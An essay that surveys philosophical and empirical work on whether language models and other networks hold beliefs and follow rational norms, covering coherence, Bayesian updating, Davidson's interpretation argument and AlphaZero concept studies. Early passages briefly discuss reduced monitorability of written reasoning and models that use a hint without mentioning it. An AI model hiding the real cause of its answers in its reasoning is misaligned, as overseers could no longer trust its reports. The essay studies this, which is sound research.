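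Written reasoning won't necessarily become more informative as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability, meaning roughly that it had become harder to tell from a model's written reasoning what the model was doing. Researchers who use this reasoning to learn a model's standards should therefore check how informative it is for each new model.

A researcher can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by editing it. Suppose a model adding 36 and 59 has written that 6 + 9 is 15 and that it will carry the 1. The researcher changes the 1 to a 2 and lets the model continue. If the answer becomes 105, the model was using the written step. If the answer is still 95 and the model doesn't comment on the change, the step probably didn't affect the answer. The model might also point out the wrong digit and correct it. That would be weaker evidence about what normally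 causes the answer, but direct evidence that the model treats carrying as a standard.

A researcher can also learn about a model's standards from reasoning that leaves out the real cause of its answer. A student who copies an answer and then invents a derivation knows that copying doesn't count as a reason. A model that uses a professor's hint without mentioning it may likewise treat the hint as an improper reason, or it may omit the hint because worked solutions in its training text rarely mention one. To separate these explanations, the researcher could ask the model whether relying on such hints is acceptable, then point out that it relied on one and see whether it changes its answer.

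### Whether coherence norms apply to language models

Researchers can test truth probes for coherence, but in *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether coherence norms apply to language models at all. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she violates a norm that applies to her, whereas a toaster is arational because no such norm applies to it.

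Their argument starts from the claim that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. If someone believes she is the head chef at a French restaurant and she isn't, her belief is wrong, but there is nothing wrong with only imagining it. The states of a model that has only learned to predict text are supposed to help it predict text. If a false picture of the world predicted the text better than a true one, the false picture would be working as it should. So these states aren't beliefs, even if they represent the world. There is also no reason to require them to be coherent, since the text is full of contradictions.

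If people fine-tune a model by rewarding truthful answers, its internal states acquire the further function of being true, and they can then be beliefs. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so the coherence norm applies as well. Hofweber and colleagues think that a suitable connection to a camera, or training on text chosen because it is true, might have the same effect.

For norms about credences, they need a definition of a model's credence. They ask the model whether p is the case and add up the probabilities it gives to every way of agreeing, as(p), and every way of disagreeing, ds(p). Its credence is then

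cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If a model agrees with probability 0.6, disagrees with probability 0.2 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. This definition doesn't force cr(p) and cr(not-p) to add up to 1, as coherence requires, so a model can violate the norm. (It also assumes that the model isn't lying, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge.)

They defend the coherence norm with an argument that the philosopher James Joyce gave in 1998. Suppose we measure inaccuracy by squaring the distance between each credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, and adding the results. A model with a credence of 0.6 in both p and not-p scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever of them is true. A model with 0.5 in both scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, so it is more accurate in either case. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more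 accurate whichever propositions are true. This gives a system a reason to be coherent if it aims at truth, but not if it aims only to predict contradictory text.

Fine-tuning may not give a model the aim of truth. As Hofweber and colleagues point out, people reward answers they believe to be true, so the model's states may acquire only the function of matching people's beliefs.

They also say that someone must have selected the training text for its truth, so text that is largely true by accident isn't enough. Suppose two networks learn from the same true text and end up with the same weights, but only one developer chose the text because it was true. On their view, one network might have beliefs while the other has none. A researcher would have to look at the developers' records to tell which, because no probe, intervention or conversation could reveal the difference.

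A norm can apply to a system that doesn't treat it as a standard. For example, developers may intend a model to be coherent, and we may be right to call its contradictions defects, even if the model doesn't treat them as defects. To find out whether it does, a researcher needs to show the model two of its own contradictory statements and see whether it treats the conflict as a reason to give one of them up.

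Testing how well models meet coherence norms is also difficult, because a fine-tuned model that contradicts itself may be failing at coherence or succeeding at imitating the contradictory text it learned from. Hofweber and colleagues suggest controlling the training text. They summarize a 2024 experiment in which Hase and colleagues, an overlapping team, trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose degree of incoherence they could control. The model's internal probabilities followed the degree of incoherence in the text. Hofweber and colleagues take this as largely supporting the view that rational norms influence models, though a model that simply copied the frequencies in its text would presumably show much the same pattern.

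### How models revise their beliefs

Other norms concern how beliefs should change. According to Bayes' rule, a believer who learns E should multiply her odds on p by how much more likely E is if p is true than if it is false:

P(p | E) / P(not-p | E) = [P(p) / P(not-p)] × [P(E | p) / P(E | not-p)].

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.2 that a patient has kidney disease, or odds of 1 to 4. It then reads a positive test result that is 9 times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it. Its odds should become 9 to 4, a credence of about 0.69.

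Hofweber and colleagues don't think this norm applies to language models yet, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a model that doesn't perceive anything. Developers can change a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it or editing its weights, but the model isn't responding to reasons when they do. The model should still be coherent after an edit. If someone edits a model to believe that a bridge opened in 1990 instead of 1930, it should also stop believing that the bridge was in use in 1950. Hase and colleagues found that current editing methods fell far short of what an ideal Bayesian would do.

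This tells us more about editing methods than about how models reason. It also seems too strict to say that models have no evidence. A person who has never seen a kidney can revise her opinion after reading a test result, and a model can read the same result in its prompt. In an experiment with political questions, Geng and colleagues showed that models change their stated opinions and related choices after reading documents. It is difficult to tell whether they change them by the right amount and for the right reason.

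In 2025, Linlu Qiu and colleagues tested how much language models update on new evidence. The models recommended flights to a user over several rounds and had to learn her preferences from her choices. An ideal Bayesian's recommendations would have kept improving, but the models' often improved little after the first round. The team then fine-tuned models to imitate the Bayesian's recommendations. These models updated much better, and they also conformed more closely to Bayes' rule on new tasks, such as online shopping. They may have learned the rule as a standard, or they may have learned a useful habit of giving more weight to the user's latest choices.

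A researcher could test for the standard by withdrawing evidence. After the kidney model has moved from 0.2 to about 0.69, she tells it that the laboratory mixed up the samples and the result belongs to someone else. If the test result was the model's reason for the change, its credence should return to about 0.2, and the decisions that depend on it should change back too. In a second conversation, she tells it only that the laboratory misspelled the patient's name, and its credence should stay at about 0.69. A model that becomes less confident after both messages is reacting to the correction itself, not to the loss of evidence.

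## Whether interpretation needs a shared core of thought

When a researcher tells the kidney model that the laboratory mixed up the samples, she can make sense of its reply because she and the model agree about a lot. For example, both take a test result to be evidence only about the patient it came from, and both accept that laboratories can make mistakes. If the model shared none of this, she couldn't tell whether it was revising a belief badly or had no belief to revise.

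A shared core is the smallest set of beliefs, concepts or inferences that an interpreter and the subject they interpret must share for ascription to be possible. Davidson argued that the two must agree about most things. Other philosophers have proposed much smaller cores, and some give reasons to doubt that there is a fixed core.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that we can't make good sense of the idea of conceptual schemes, or systems of categories, so different that nobody can translate the beliefs of one into the terms of the other. People often ascribe such schemes to distant cultures, or to scientists on either side of a scientific revolution. Davidson points out that the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who thought the Hopi language contained a metaphysics too alien to match with ours, used English to explain what Hopi sentences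 mean.

Adapted to cover any thinker, and with its implicit premises written out, the argument is:

1. A belief has the content it has because of its place among other beliefs.
2. An interpreter can therefore identify one of a thinker's beliefs only by ascribing many others around it, and at the start she has to assume that these are mostly beliefs she shares.
3. Two thinkers disagree only if their beliefs are about the same thing, so she can identify a disagreement only against a background of agreement.
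4. A wholly alien thinker would share no significant range of beliefs with her.
5. She therefore couldn't identify any of its beliefs, or even discover that it disagreed with her.
6. She can recognize something as a thinker only by identifying some of its beliefs.
7. So she couldn't recognize a wholly alien thinker as a thinker.

Davidson relies on the first premise here without stating it, but he states it in *Thought and Talk* (1975). The sixth premise rests on his view that speaking requires many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions, which we can hardly ascribe to someone whose words we can't translate.

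Davidson illustrates the need for agreement with two kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl, which differ mainly in where the rear mast stands. In his example, a ketch sails past and your companion admires the "handsome yawl". If he has good eyesight and a clear view, he is probably using the word "yawl" differently from you rather than mistaking the mast's position. You can work this out because you agree with him about almost everything else, including that there is a boat and that he is looking at it. With less agreement, nothing may settle whether he differs from you in his beliefs or in his concepts. Davidson makes the same point about a man who calls emeralds "blue".

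Davidson doesn't think we could recognize an alien scheme by the way it organizes the world or fits the evidence unless we could translate it. We can organize a closet only by arranging the things in it, so a language that organized the world would have to pick out things in the world, and we could begin to translate it. A theory that fitted all possible evidence would be true, so an alien scheme would be largely true but untranslatable. Davidson thinks we don't understand truth apart from translation. He appeals to the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth to yield lines like "'Es regnet' is true if and only if it is raining", where the right-hand side translates the quoted sentence.

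This last step seems too quick. Someone who knows little mathematics can understand the claim that a theorem in a journal is true, even if she couldn't restate the theorem. Davidson could answer that she is relying on mathematicians who can restate it, and that nobody could restate a wholly alien theory. But that would show only that we couldn't state the alien truths.

Davidson argues that if we can't make sense of conceptual schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same either, so he doesn't conclude that all speakers share one scheme. His argument requires a lot of agreement between an interpreter and the thinker being interpreted, but he doesn't name any belief that every such pair must share.

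For example, suppose an English speaker has beliefs 1 to 100, a Saturnian speaker has beliefs 51 to 150, and a Plutonian speaker has beliefs 101 to 200. The Saturnian speaker shares half her beliefs with each of the others, but the other two share none. She might be able to interpret both even though neither could interpret the other.

Davidson considers a similar chain of translations and replies that we would first have to know that the Saturnian was translating Plutonian. She might tell us so, but then we would wonder whether we had translated her correctly. This reply is less convincing if our translation of Saturnian has worked well wherever we could check it. Suppose she follows a page of Plutonian instructions and builds a working radio. We would have good evidence that the page meant something and that its writer knew about radios, even though we couldn't translate any of it. That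 counts against the sixth premise, at least if that premise requires us to interpret the thinker's own words.

### From unrecognizable to impossible

The argument so far concerns what an interpreter could find out. To conclude that there are no wholly alien thinkers, we need another premise:

8. Any thinker could be recognized as a thinker.

Davidson's paper contains the cautious conclusion that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts or beliefs radically different from ours. It also contains a stronger one, that an activity we can't interpret as language isn't speech. Davidson believes the stronger claim too, but admits that it needs an argument and would be unconvincing if he merely stipulated it.

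An interpretationist has a reason to accept the eighth premise, because on that view to have beliefs is to fit a good enough interpretation. A representationalist has no such reason, and can agree with McGinn that there might be thinkers whom nobody could interpret. A researcher who fails to find any beliefs in a network can therefore infer that it has none only if she already accepts interpretationism. Otherwise, she may have failed only because her method is limited.

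### Logical aliens

Davidson held that we must share a large body of mostly true everyday beliefs with anyone we interpret. A more modest proposal is that we must share only basic logic. In *The Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), the logician Gottlob Frege imagined beings who reject a basic law of logic, such as the law that every object is identical with itself. He was arguing against philosophers who thought that the laws of logic describe how human minds happen to work. If those philosophers were right, other minds might work by other laws.

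Conant's *The Search for Logically Alien Thought* (1991) reconstructs Frege's reply as a dilemma. If Frege's opponent says that the aliens' judgements conflict with ours, he means that they can't both be true, so he is relying on the logic he claimed was only ours. If he says only that the aliens make different noises from us, as two cows might from each other, he has given no reason to think they are judging anything. Frege himself said that if we met such beings, we would have found "a hitherto unknown type of madness".

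Some interpreters of Frege suggest that a thinker must acknowledge the laws of logic, by accepting that a contradiction is a mistake when someone points it out. This is milder than requiring every thought to obey the laws, which can't be the shared core because people contradict themselves all the time. A chess player who moves a knight wrongly and then takes the move back is still playing chess, but someone who sees nothing wrong with the move probably isn't. On this reading, the shared core is a reasoning standard, which people can hold even if they make many bad inferences.

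We usually respond to an apparent logical alien by changing our translation. Many programming languages have a value called NaN, short for "not a number", which a program counts as unequal to itself. We conclude that the equality symbol tests for something slightly different from identity, not that the computer rejects the law of identity.

The idea that there might be illogical minds beyond our understanding resembles Descartes's belief that God could have made contradictions true, although we can't conceive how. Descartes compared this to a mountain, which we can touch but can't put our arms around. Conant objects that this requires us to think about something we have just called unthinkable.

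He thinks the same problem affects Frege's apparent conclusion that logical aliens are impossible. If the words "illogical thought" don't describe anything, then "there can be no illogical thought" doesn't rule anything out. This resembles Davidson's refusal to say either that there are many conceptual schemes or that there is one. An interpreter who accepts this argument should say that nobody has yet explained what it would mean for a network to be a logical alien, rather than claim to have proved that it can't be one.

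### Minimal rationality

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, asks how rational a creature has to be to have beliefs, and rules out two extreme answers. One is that it needs no rationality. On this view, a person believes whatever she would assent to, whether or not she draws conclusions from it or acts on it. But then we could not use her beliefs to predict what she will do.

Cherniak uses a Sherlock Holmes story to show how much reasoning we normally expect of people. To find a hidden photograph, Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire". The photograph's owner runs in and takes it from its hiding place. Holmes could predict this only because he expected her to combine her beliefs about smoke, fire and photographs and act on the result.

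The other extreme, that a believer must draw every conclusion she would consider useful, is too strict. People forget things, and many useful conclusions are too hard for them. For example, mathematicians have wanted for centuries to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, follows from the axioms of number theory. They still don't know, but they believe the axioms. Even a creature with the resources of a whole galaxy would have too little time and memory to meet this standard.

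Cherniak concludes that a believer must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful given her beliefs and desires. Suppose we ascribe to someone the beliefs that it is raining, that the dam will break if it rains, and that she will drown if the dam breaks. If she wants to live but never draws conclusions from such beliefs, even when her life depends on it, we have no reason to ascribe them to her. A believer must also avoid enough inappropriate actions, because a creature that acted at random would eventually do something appropriate to any beliefs we ascribed to it.

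A believer must remove some contradictions from her beliefs but may overlook others. Cherniak criticizes Davidson for demanding more consistency than this. Davidson doubted that anything could clearly convince us that a man preferred a to b, b to c and c to a at the same time. Cherniak replies that people often have inconsistent preferences, and that we can explain why. The conflict may be hard to see, or a person may recall the conflicting attitudes only in different situations.

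Dennett had objected that any standard below perfection would be arbitrary. Cherniak answers that the right standard depends on the subject's psychology. We know roughly which inferences people find easy, and we expect those first. If someone is thinking both that the landlord will be angry if she plays the trumpet and that she is playing it, we expect her to conclude that the landlord will be angry. If she isn't thinking about one of those beliefs, missing the inference counts less against her.

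Logical form alone doesn't determine how easy people find a reasoning problem. In an experiment that the philosopher Stephen Stich describes, people had to decide which envelopes to turn over to test the rule "If it is sealed, then it has a 5d stamp on it" (5d is five old British pence). Of 24 people, 22 correctly chose the sealed envelope and the one with a different stamp, whereas people do far worse on a less realistic problem with the same logical form.

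In *Feasible Inferences*, Cherniak adds that very little of our theory of which inferences humans find easy must apply to every possible agent. A researcher therefore shouldn't conclude that a network has no beliefs just because it misses an inference that people find obvious. She first needs to find out which inferences are easy for that network.

Minimal rationality is also not a shared core in the strict sense. Cherniak leaves open whether every believer must be able to make a few obvious inferences, such as modus ponens (inferring "q" from "if p then q" and "p"). Suppose that no particular inference is required, and that making any 4 of 10 basic kinds is enough. One believer might make only the first four and another only the last four. Both would be minimally rational, but they would have no inference in common. An interpreter who could make all ten would understand both of them, though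 they might not understand each other.

### Putnam's minimal principle

The weakest candidate comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. As Conant recounts, Putnam at first thought that scientists might have good reason to give up any truth, however obvious it seemed. After all, they had given up the idea that nobody can return to her starting point by travelling in a straight line. Later, he argued for at least one exception, which he called the minimal principle of contradiction:

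- Usual principle: no statement is both true and false.
- Minimal principle: not every statement is both true and false.

The difference matters because some philosophers reject the usual principle. They think "This sentence is false" is both true and false, since it seems to be true if it is false and false if it is true. They can still accept the minimal principle, because they don't think "Paris is in France" is both true and false.

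Putnam argued that no circumstances could make it rational to give up the minimal principle, because rational argument depends on it. Someone who thought that every statement was both true and false could never use evidence to rule anything out. (In a still later paper, Putnam came closer to Conant's position and said that we can't make clear sense of the question whether such a principle could be revised.)

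The minimal principle is too demanding if every thinker must believe it, because animals and young children may have beliefs without any concept of a true statement. If a thinker's beliefs only have to fit the principle, it is very easy to satisfy. The device beside the window satisfies it by staying silent when the glass is dry, but the principle doesn't help us decide whether the device's signal means rain or just falling water. Perhaps every thinker satisfies the principle, but an interpreter needs to share much more with a system before she can say what it thinks.

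### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel accuses Davidson of a kind of idealism, the view that reality depends on minds. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* formulates the thesis Nagel has in mind roughly as the claim that, necessarily, if something exists, then someone who counts as one of us could conceive that it exists. The philosopher T. R. Edward notes that Nagel doesn't define "us" but clearly excludes people whose mental age is permanently nine.

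In his objection, Nagel imagines people who can talk and have many true beliefs but could never understand general relativity. If they were the only people in the world, general relativity would still describe it, and a philosopher among them who argued that nothing could lie beyond their understanding would be wrong. We may likewise be unable to understand the thoughts of some more intelligent beings. If so, that inability is no reason to deny that they have such thoughts.

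Davidson can answer part of this. He insists that objective truth survives his argument, and nothing in his premises requires that we can conceive of every star or particle. His argument limits only which thinkers we can recognize. He also allows that translation can fail locally. A language may have words with no equivalents in another, and we can identify these gaps as long as we can translate most of what surrounds them. Nagel's nine-year-olds agree with us about everyday things such as tables and weather, and they could easily tell that we think, because we would answer their questions and build things they couldn't. Nagel has therefore described a partial failure of translation, while Davidson's argument for a shared core needs to rule out only total failure.

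However, we can repeat Nagel's comparison. Suppose a second group stands to us as we stand to the nine-year-olds, a third group stands to the second in the same way, and so on. Each group could recognize the next as thinkers, but after enough steps we might share almost nothing with the last group. It is hard to believe that its members would have no thoughts just because we could not recognize them as thinkers.

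Davidson's followers could reply that the last group's members can at least interpret one another. That would save the eighth premise, if "could be recognized" means recognized by some possible interpreter. But they would have to give up the idea that a thinker must share a core of thought with humans. They could still hold that all belief is interpretable, but a human researcher's failure to interpret a network wouldn't show that it had no beliefs.

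### Stich and similarity to ourselves

Stich objects that ascribing beliefs requires no fixed minimum of shared thought. In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), he argues that to say someone believes that p is roughly to say that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "p" sincerely. Similarity comes in degrees, and which similarities matter depends on our purpose in ascribing the belief.

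He describes an elderly woman, Mrs. T, who is losing her memory. As a young woman, she knew a great deal about the assassination of President McKinley. Near the end of her life, she still says that McKinley was assassinated, but she can't say whether he is alive or dead, or what an assassination is. Most people would say that she no longer believes that McKinley was assassinated. But she lost the belief gradually, and no single forgotten fact marks when it disappeared.

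On this account, a network could be hard to interpret simply because it is unlike us. Its states might guide its behaviour very well even if no English sentence described them. Our failure to interpret it would then be evidence that it differs from us, but not that it thinks badly or doesn't think at all.

A Davidsonian can welcome the example of Mrs. T, because it supports the first premise. As she forgets related facts, her belief about McKinley loses its content. The change is gradual, but its beginning and end can still differ, as day and night do.

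The more important disagreement is about which similarities count. For Davidson, ascription depends on whether a creature's attitudes form a largely coherent and correct pattern, not on whether it resembles us. A Martian who reasoned well from strange evidence might then be easier to interpret than a confused human neighbour. But we have to judge for ourselves what is correct and which conclusions the evidence supports, so in practice an interpreter may find it difficult to separate rationality from similarity to herself, especially when a network reasons well in a way she doesn't recognize.

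### A network trained on a consistent but false corpus

An imagined network can help test the candidates for a shared core. Its developers train it only on a huge library describing a world where ice sinks, iron floats and every city is in the wrong country. They check that the library doesn't contradict itself. The network has no camera, and nobody corrects its answers.

The network then answers questions that the library doesn't cover. It answers that the ice in a half-frozen pond is at the bottom, and that someone who wanted to skate there would have to wait until the ice had built up to the surface. When a researcher points out that two of its answers conflict, it withdraws one and explains why. Because it draws useful conclusions and repairs some inconsistencies, there is a good case that it is minimally rational. It also seems to acknowledge basic logic, and it easily satisfies Putnam's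 minimal principle.

A network that says ice sinks and iron floats does badly under truth charity, which favors interpretations that make its beliefs true. Reading "ice" as "iron" and "iron" as "ice" would make both of these beliefs true. But the network also says that ice forms when water freezes, and the new reading would turn that into a false belief about iron.

A more radical reading takes the network to be marking as false every sentence it appears to accept. This preserves the network's logic if the interpreter also swaps "and" with "or". Normally, someone accepts "A and B" exactly when she accepts both parts. If apparent acceptance is really rejection, the network rejects the combination exactly when it rejects both parts, which is how "or" works. On this reading, when the network appears to accept "ice sinks" and "iron floats", it is correctly rejecting both.

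But the reversed reading does very badly with the cities. Suppose that there are 200 countries and the network puts Paris in Italy. The two readings compare as follows:

| Statements about Paris | Ordinary reading | Reversed reading |
|---|---|---|
| It is in Italy | Wrong | Right |
| It is in France | Wrong | Right |
| It is in one of the other 198 countries (198 statements) | Right about all 198 | Wrong about all 198 |

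The table also shows a problem with truth charity. On the ordinary reading, nearly everything the network would volunteer about the location of cities is false, but it is right about 99% of the simple statements that a researcher could ask it to judge. Whether most of its beliefs are true therefore depends on how the researcher counts them. A coherent thinker can't easily be wrong about everything, so a Davidsonian could say that this result supports him. But the network's true beliefs are mostly about where cities are not, and knowing 198 countries that don't contain Paris is little help in finding it.

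Humanity charity seems to suit the network much better, because someone who had read only this library would also believe that ice sinks. But the interpreter has to read the library as English to say what it is evidence for, so she assumes that its words mean the same for the network as they do for her. Whether they do may depend partly on how the library came to exist and how the network learned from it.

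The network may also not be wrong, because its beliefs may be about a different world. The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi has suggested that language models, which have no senses, build a self-contained model of a world rather than of *the* world. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, uses Davidson's argument to question this distinction. He proposes that a model's words are about the same world as ours, though the model may refer to it imperfectly.

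On Denson's view, the network in the example could have false beliefs about ice, while on Fazi's it might be right about the ice in its own world. One test would be to connect the network to a camera and show it ice floating in a glass. If it treats this as evidence against what it learned from the library, its earlier belief was plausibly about the ice we know. If it keeps the library's ice separate from the ice it sees, as a reader keeps a novel separate from the news, it may have learned only what is true according to the library.

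### Sharing beliefs, inferences or standards

The network in this example still shares many background beliefs with us, such as that ice is frozen water, that ponds are wet and that people skate. The developers could replace these too, until we accepted hardly any of its sentences about ice. At some point, an interpreter would no longer have a good reason to say that the network's word "ice" referred to ice. A Davidsonian would say that the network's beliefs about ice had disappeared along with the agreement. A representationalist could say that the network still had beliefs, but that she could no longer tell what they were about.

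Even then, she might be able to follow some of its inferences. If the network accepts "All blickets are dorps" and "This is a blicket" and concludes "This is a dorp", she can see that the step is valid without knowing what a blicket is. She does need to assume that it is accepting these sentences and not rejecting them, because the reversed reading would also preserve the validity. Sharing beliefs also isn't enough for sharing inferences. A database may store thousands of sentences that we accept and never draw a conclusion from any of them, so by Cherniak's test it doesn't believe what it stores.

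Reasoning standards can differ even between systems that share most of their beliefs and inferences. Suppose two copies of the false-corpus network see the floating ice and recognize that it conflicts with the library. One decides that the library was wrong, and the other that the camera is faulty. Each has removed the contradiction, so coherence doesn't favour either. They differ in whether they treat observation or written testimony as better evidence.

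We can understand the second copy without sharing its standard, since people also distrust cameras and sometimes have good reason to. But we need some sign that it distinguishes good grounds from bad ones. For example, it might check whether the camera shows other objects correctly, and change its mind if it does. If it dismissed every observation that conflicted with the library and accepted every one that agreed, we could still predict its answers, but we would have much less reason to say it was weighing evidence by its own standard, and more reason to say it was just repeating the library.

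## Networks with little or no human inheritance

The network in the last example learned a false picture of the world, but it learned from English sentences, so an interpreter could start from English. Other networks have never processed a sentence. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and some networks learn from protein or DNA sequences. To work out what these networks represent, an interpreter has to start from something other than a shared language.

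### What a network can share with us

Human inheritance is what a system has received from human thought. People get some of theirs through biological descent, which gives them similar senses, needs and brains. A network can get it through human-written data, which contains our categories and mistakes, or through human feedback, which passes on what people approve of. If a network deals with the same world or task as we do, that also gives an interpreter a starting point, but it isn't inheritance, since two systems can study the same chessboard without learning anything from each other.

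| Kind of system | Biological descent | Human-written data | Human feedback | Shared world or task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | No | Nearly all its training data | Usually | The world as people write about it |
| Language model further trained by trial and error | No | Yes, in the first phase | Sometimes | Also tasks with answers a program can check |
| Self-play game system | No | No | No | The rules and aim of the game |
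| Protein or genome model | No | No | No | Living things, through their sequences |

A language model can be trained by trial and error, without anyone showing it how to reason. It attempts problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and a program rewards right answers. In January 2025, the company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that went straight from predicting text to this kind of training. Its written reasoning was often hard to read and mixed several languages. The model had learned its words from human text, but the rewards did little to keep it using them as people do.

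AlphaZero's row also needs some qualification. Chess is a human invention, and AlphaZero's designers supplied the rules and the format of the board. They always presented the position from the side of the player about to move, so the distinction between "mine" and "yours", which the Othello network had to learn, was in AlphaZero's input from the start. (A genome model may train on human DNA. It then receives something from human bodies, but still nothing from human thought.)

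### Whether language models share our cultural history

Herrmann and Levinstein write that language models "lack shared evolutionary or cultural history with us", and that we therefore can't assume the common ground with them that we have with other people. They are clearly right about evolution, but the claim about culture is harder to accept, because they also explain that these models learn from much of the internet and then from people's ratings of their answers.

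Perhaps they mean that a language model has never taken part in a culture. A historian who knows ancient Rome only from its books never took part in Roman life either, but she shares a great deal with the Romans that someone who had never heard of them would not. A language model is in a similar position, except that the historian can also compare what she reads with her own life.

Training on human text gives a model common ground with people, but it doesn't always make ascription easier. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of toothache can describe one well, whether or not any of its states works like pain. Human text also makes it hard to tell whether a truth probe detects what the model believes or what people believe. AlphaZero doesn't have this problem, because its training data contain no human opinions about chess for its activations to reproduce.

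### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and a value, v, that estimates the game's result. The search uses the network to explore possible continuations and choose a move. Training begins with random weights. The program plays many games against itself, and gradient descent adjusts the network to predict the moves the search preferred and the results of the games.

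McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, asked whether the network had come to represent concepts that chess players use. They took many of the concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for mobility, king safety and the like. They wrote 116 more themselves, including forks and pins. They then trained linear probes on positions from 100,000 archived human games to predict each concept from the network's activations, at every layer and in many versions of the network saved during a million training steps.

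For concepts that come in degrees, they measured the probe's accuracy by r², a score like the one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for reconstructed activations. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For Stockfish's overall score of a position, r² was very low early in training but rose above 0.75 in the middle layers after 64,000 steps. The network also learned to represent whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which suggests that it looks at least one move ahead even without the search. A second training run gave very similar results.

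As controls, McGrath and colleagues trained probes on the raw board and on random numbers. Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's activations than from the raw board, so the network had partly computed them.

The probe's largest disagreements with Stockfish are especially useful for thinking about charity. In 12 of the most extreme cases, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore this because Stockfish's search plays out a series of captures before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the captures, so its network has to allow for the ones still to come. An interpreter who only counted agreement with Stockfish would record 12 errors, but one who considered how each program uses its evaluation would have no reason to call any of them a mistake.

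McGrath and colleagues could look only for concepts that someone had already defined, and they used positions from human games, where human concepts presumably work best. Their probes, like others, show only correlation. Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, had low scores, but the probes could use only a few of the activations and so may have missed information spread across the board. McGrath and colleagues say that no value of r² marks the point where a concept is definitely present.

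### Unfamiliar concepts and four grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, started from AlphaZero's choices instead of a list of human concepts. Their method has four main steps:

1. Collect positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, prefer different moves. These are likely to involve something the program learned late.
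2. For such a position, compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. Find a direction v in the activations for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ comes from the chosen line and z⁻ from a rejected one. (If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality goes the other way.) Prefer directions that use few activations.
3. Keep the direction only if another network can learn from it. The student is an early version of AlphaZero that seldom finds the right moves in these positions. It trains on some examples and has to do better on new ones.
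4. Keep the direction only if activations from AlphaZero's own games can reproduce it better than activations from human games can.

Step 3 removed 97.6% of the candidates, and step 4 removed 27.1% of the rest. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass step 3 and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve some puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers if each stage had equally many puzzles:

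| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 52. This is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and the fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before. The final puzzles may also have been easier. Schut and colleagues compared their student network with one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

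In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking the opponent to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance left the opponent's king less protected. In one continuation, this let AlphaZero give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The grandmaster called the idea clever, and after solving none of the first four puzzles for this concept, solved two of the four new ones.

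Most parts of the concept are familiar to chess players, who already knew that a bishop can provoke a weakness. AlphaZero's way of combining this with other ideas seems new, as does how little importance it gave to the queen.

Step 3 also made the study much more likely to find concepts that people could learn. The 97.6% no doubt included many directions that fitted only one position, so they can't all be counted as concepts beyond human understanding. But if AlphaZero has concepts that are very hard to teach, most were probably in that group. One concept that passed was about valuing space above material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle for this concept before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues think the concept may be inherently difficult or need more examples.

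### Rules and an objective instead of shared language

Neither of these studies required AlphaZero to understand language. Researchers knew what its inputs and moves were from the rules of chess, and they knew its purpose from the training objective. This removes much of the difficulty of inferring beliefs and desires together. Training adjusted v to match the results of games, with a win counting as high, and the search favours moves that lead to a high v. It would therefore be very strange to interpret AlphaZero as wanting to lose and being wrong about every position.

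The game also provides a standard of truth that doesn't depend on human opinion. For positions with seven pieces or fewer, computers have worked out the result of perfect play. A researcher can compare v with these results to measure how often the network is right. Davidson's interpreter, by contrast, has to assume that an unknown speaker is mostly right before she can begin.

A system's known objective can be a better guide to interpreting its behavior than the assumption that it wants what we would want. Nothing in AlphaZero's training rewards speed. If a win is worth 1 however long it takes, winning in 5 moves and winning in 50 have the same expected utility, so choosing the slower win is no evidence that AlphaZero overlooked the faster one. An interpreter who ascribed human desires to AlphaZero would conclude that it had, because human players nearly always prefer the quick win. Schut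 and colleagues found that AlphaZero sometimes chose slow strategic wins.

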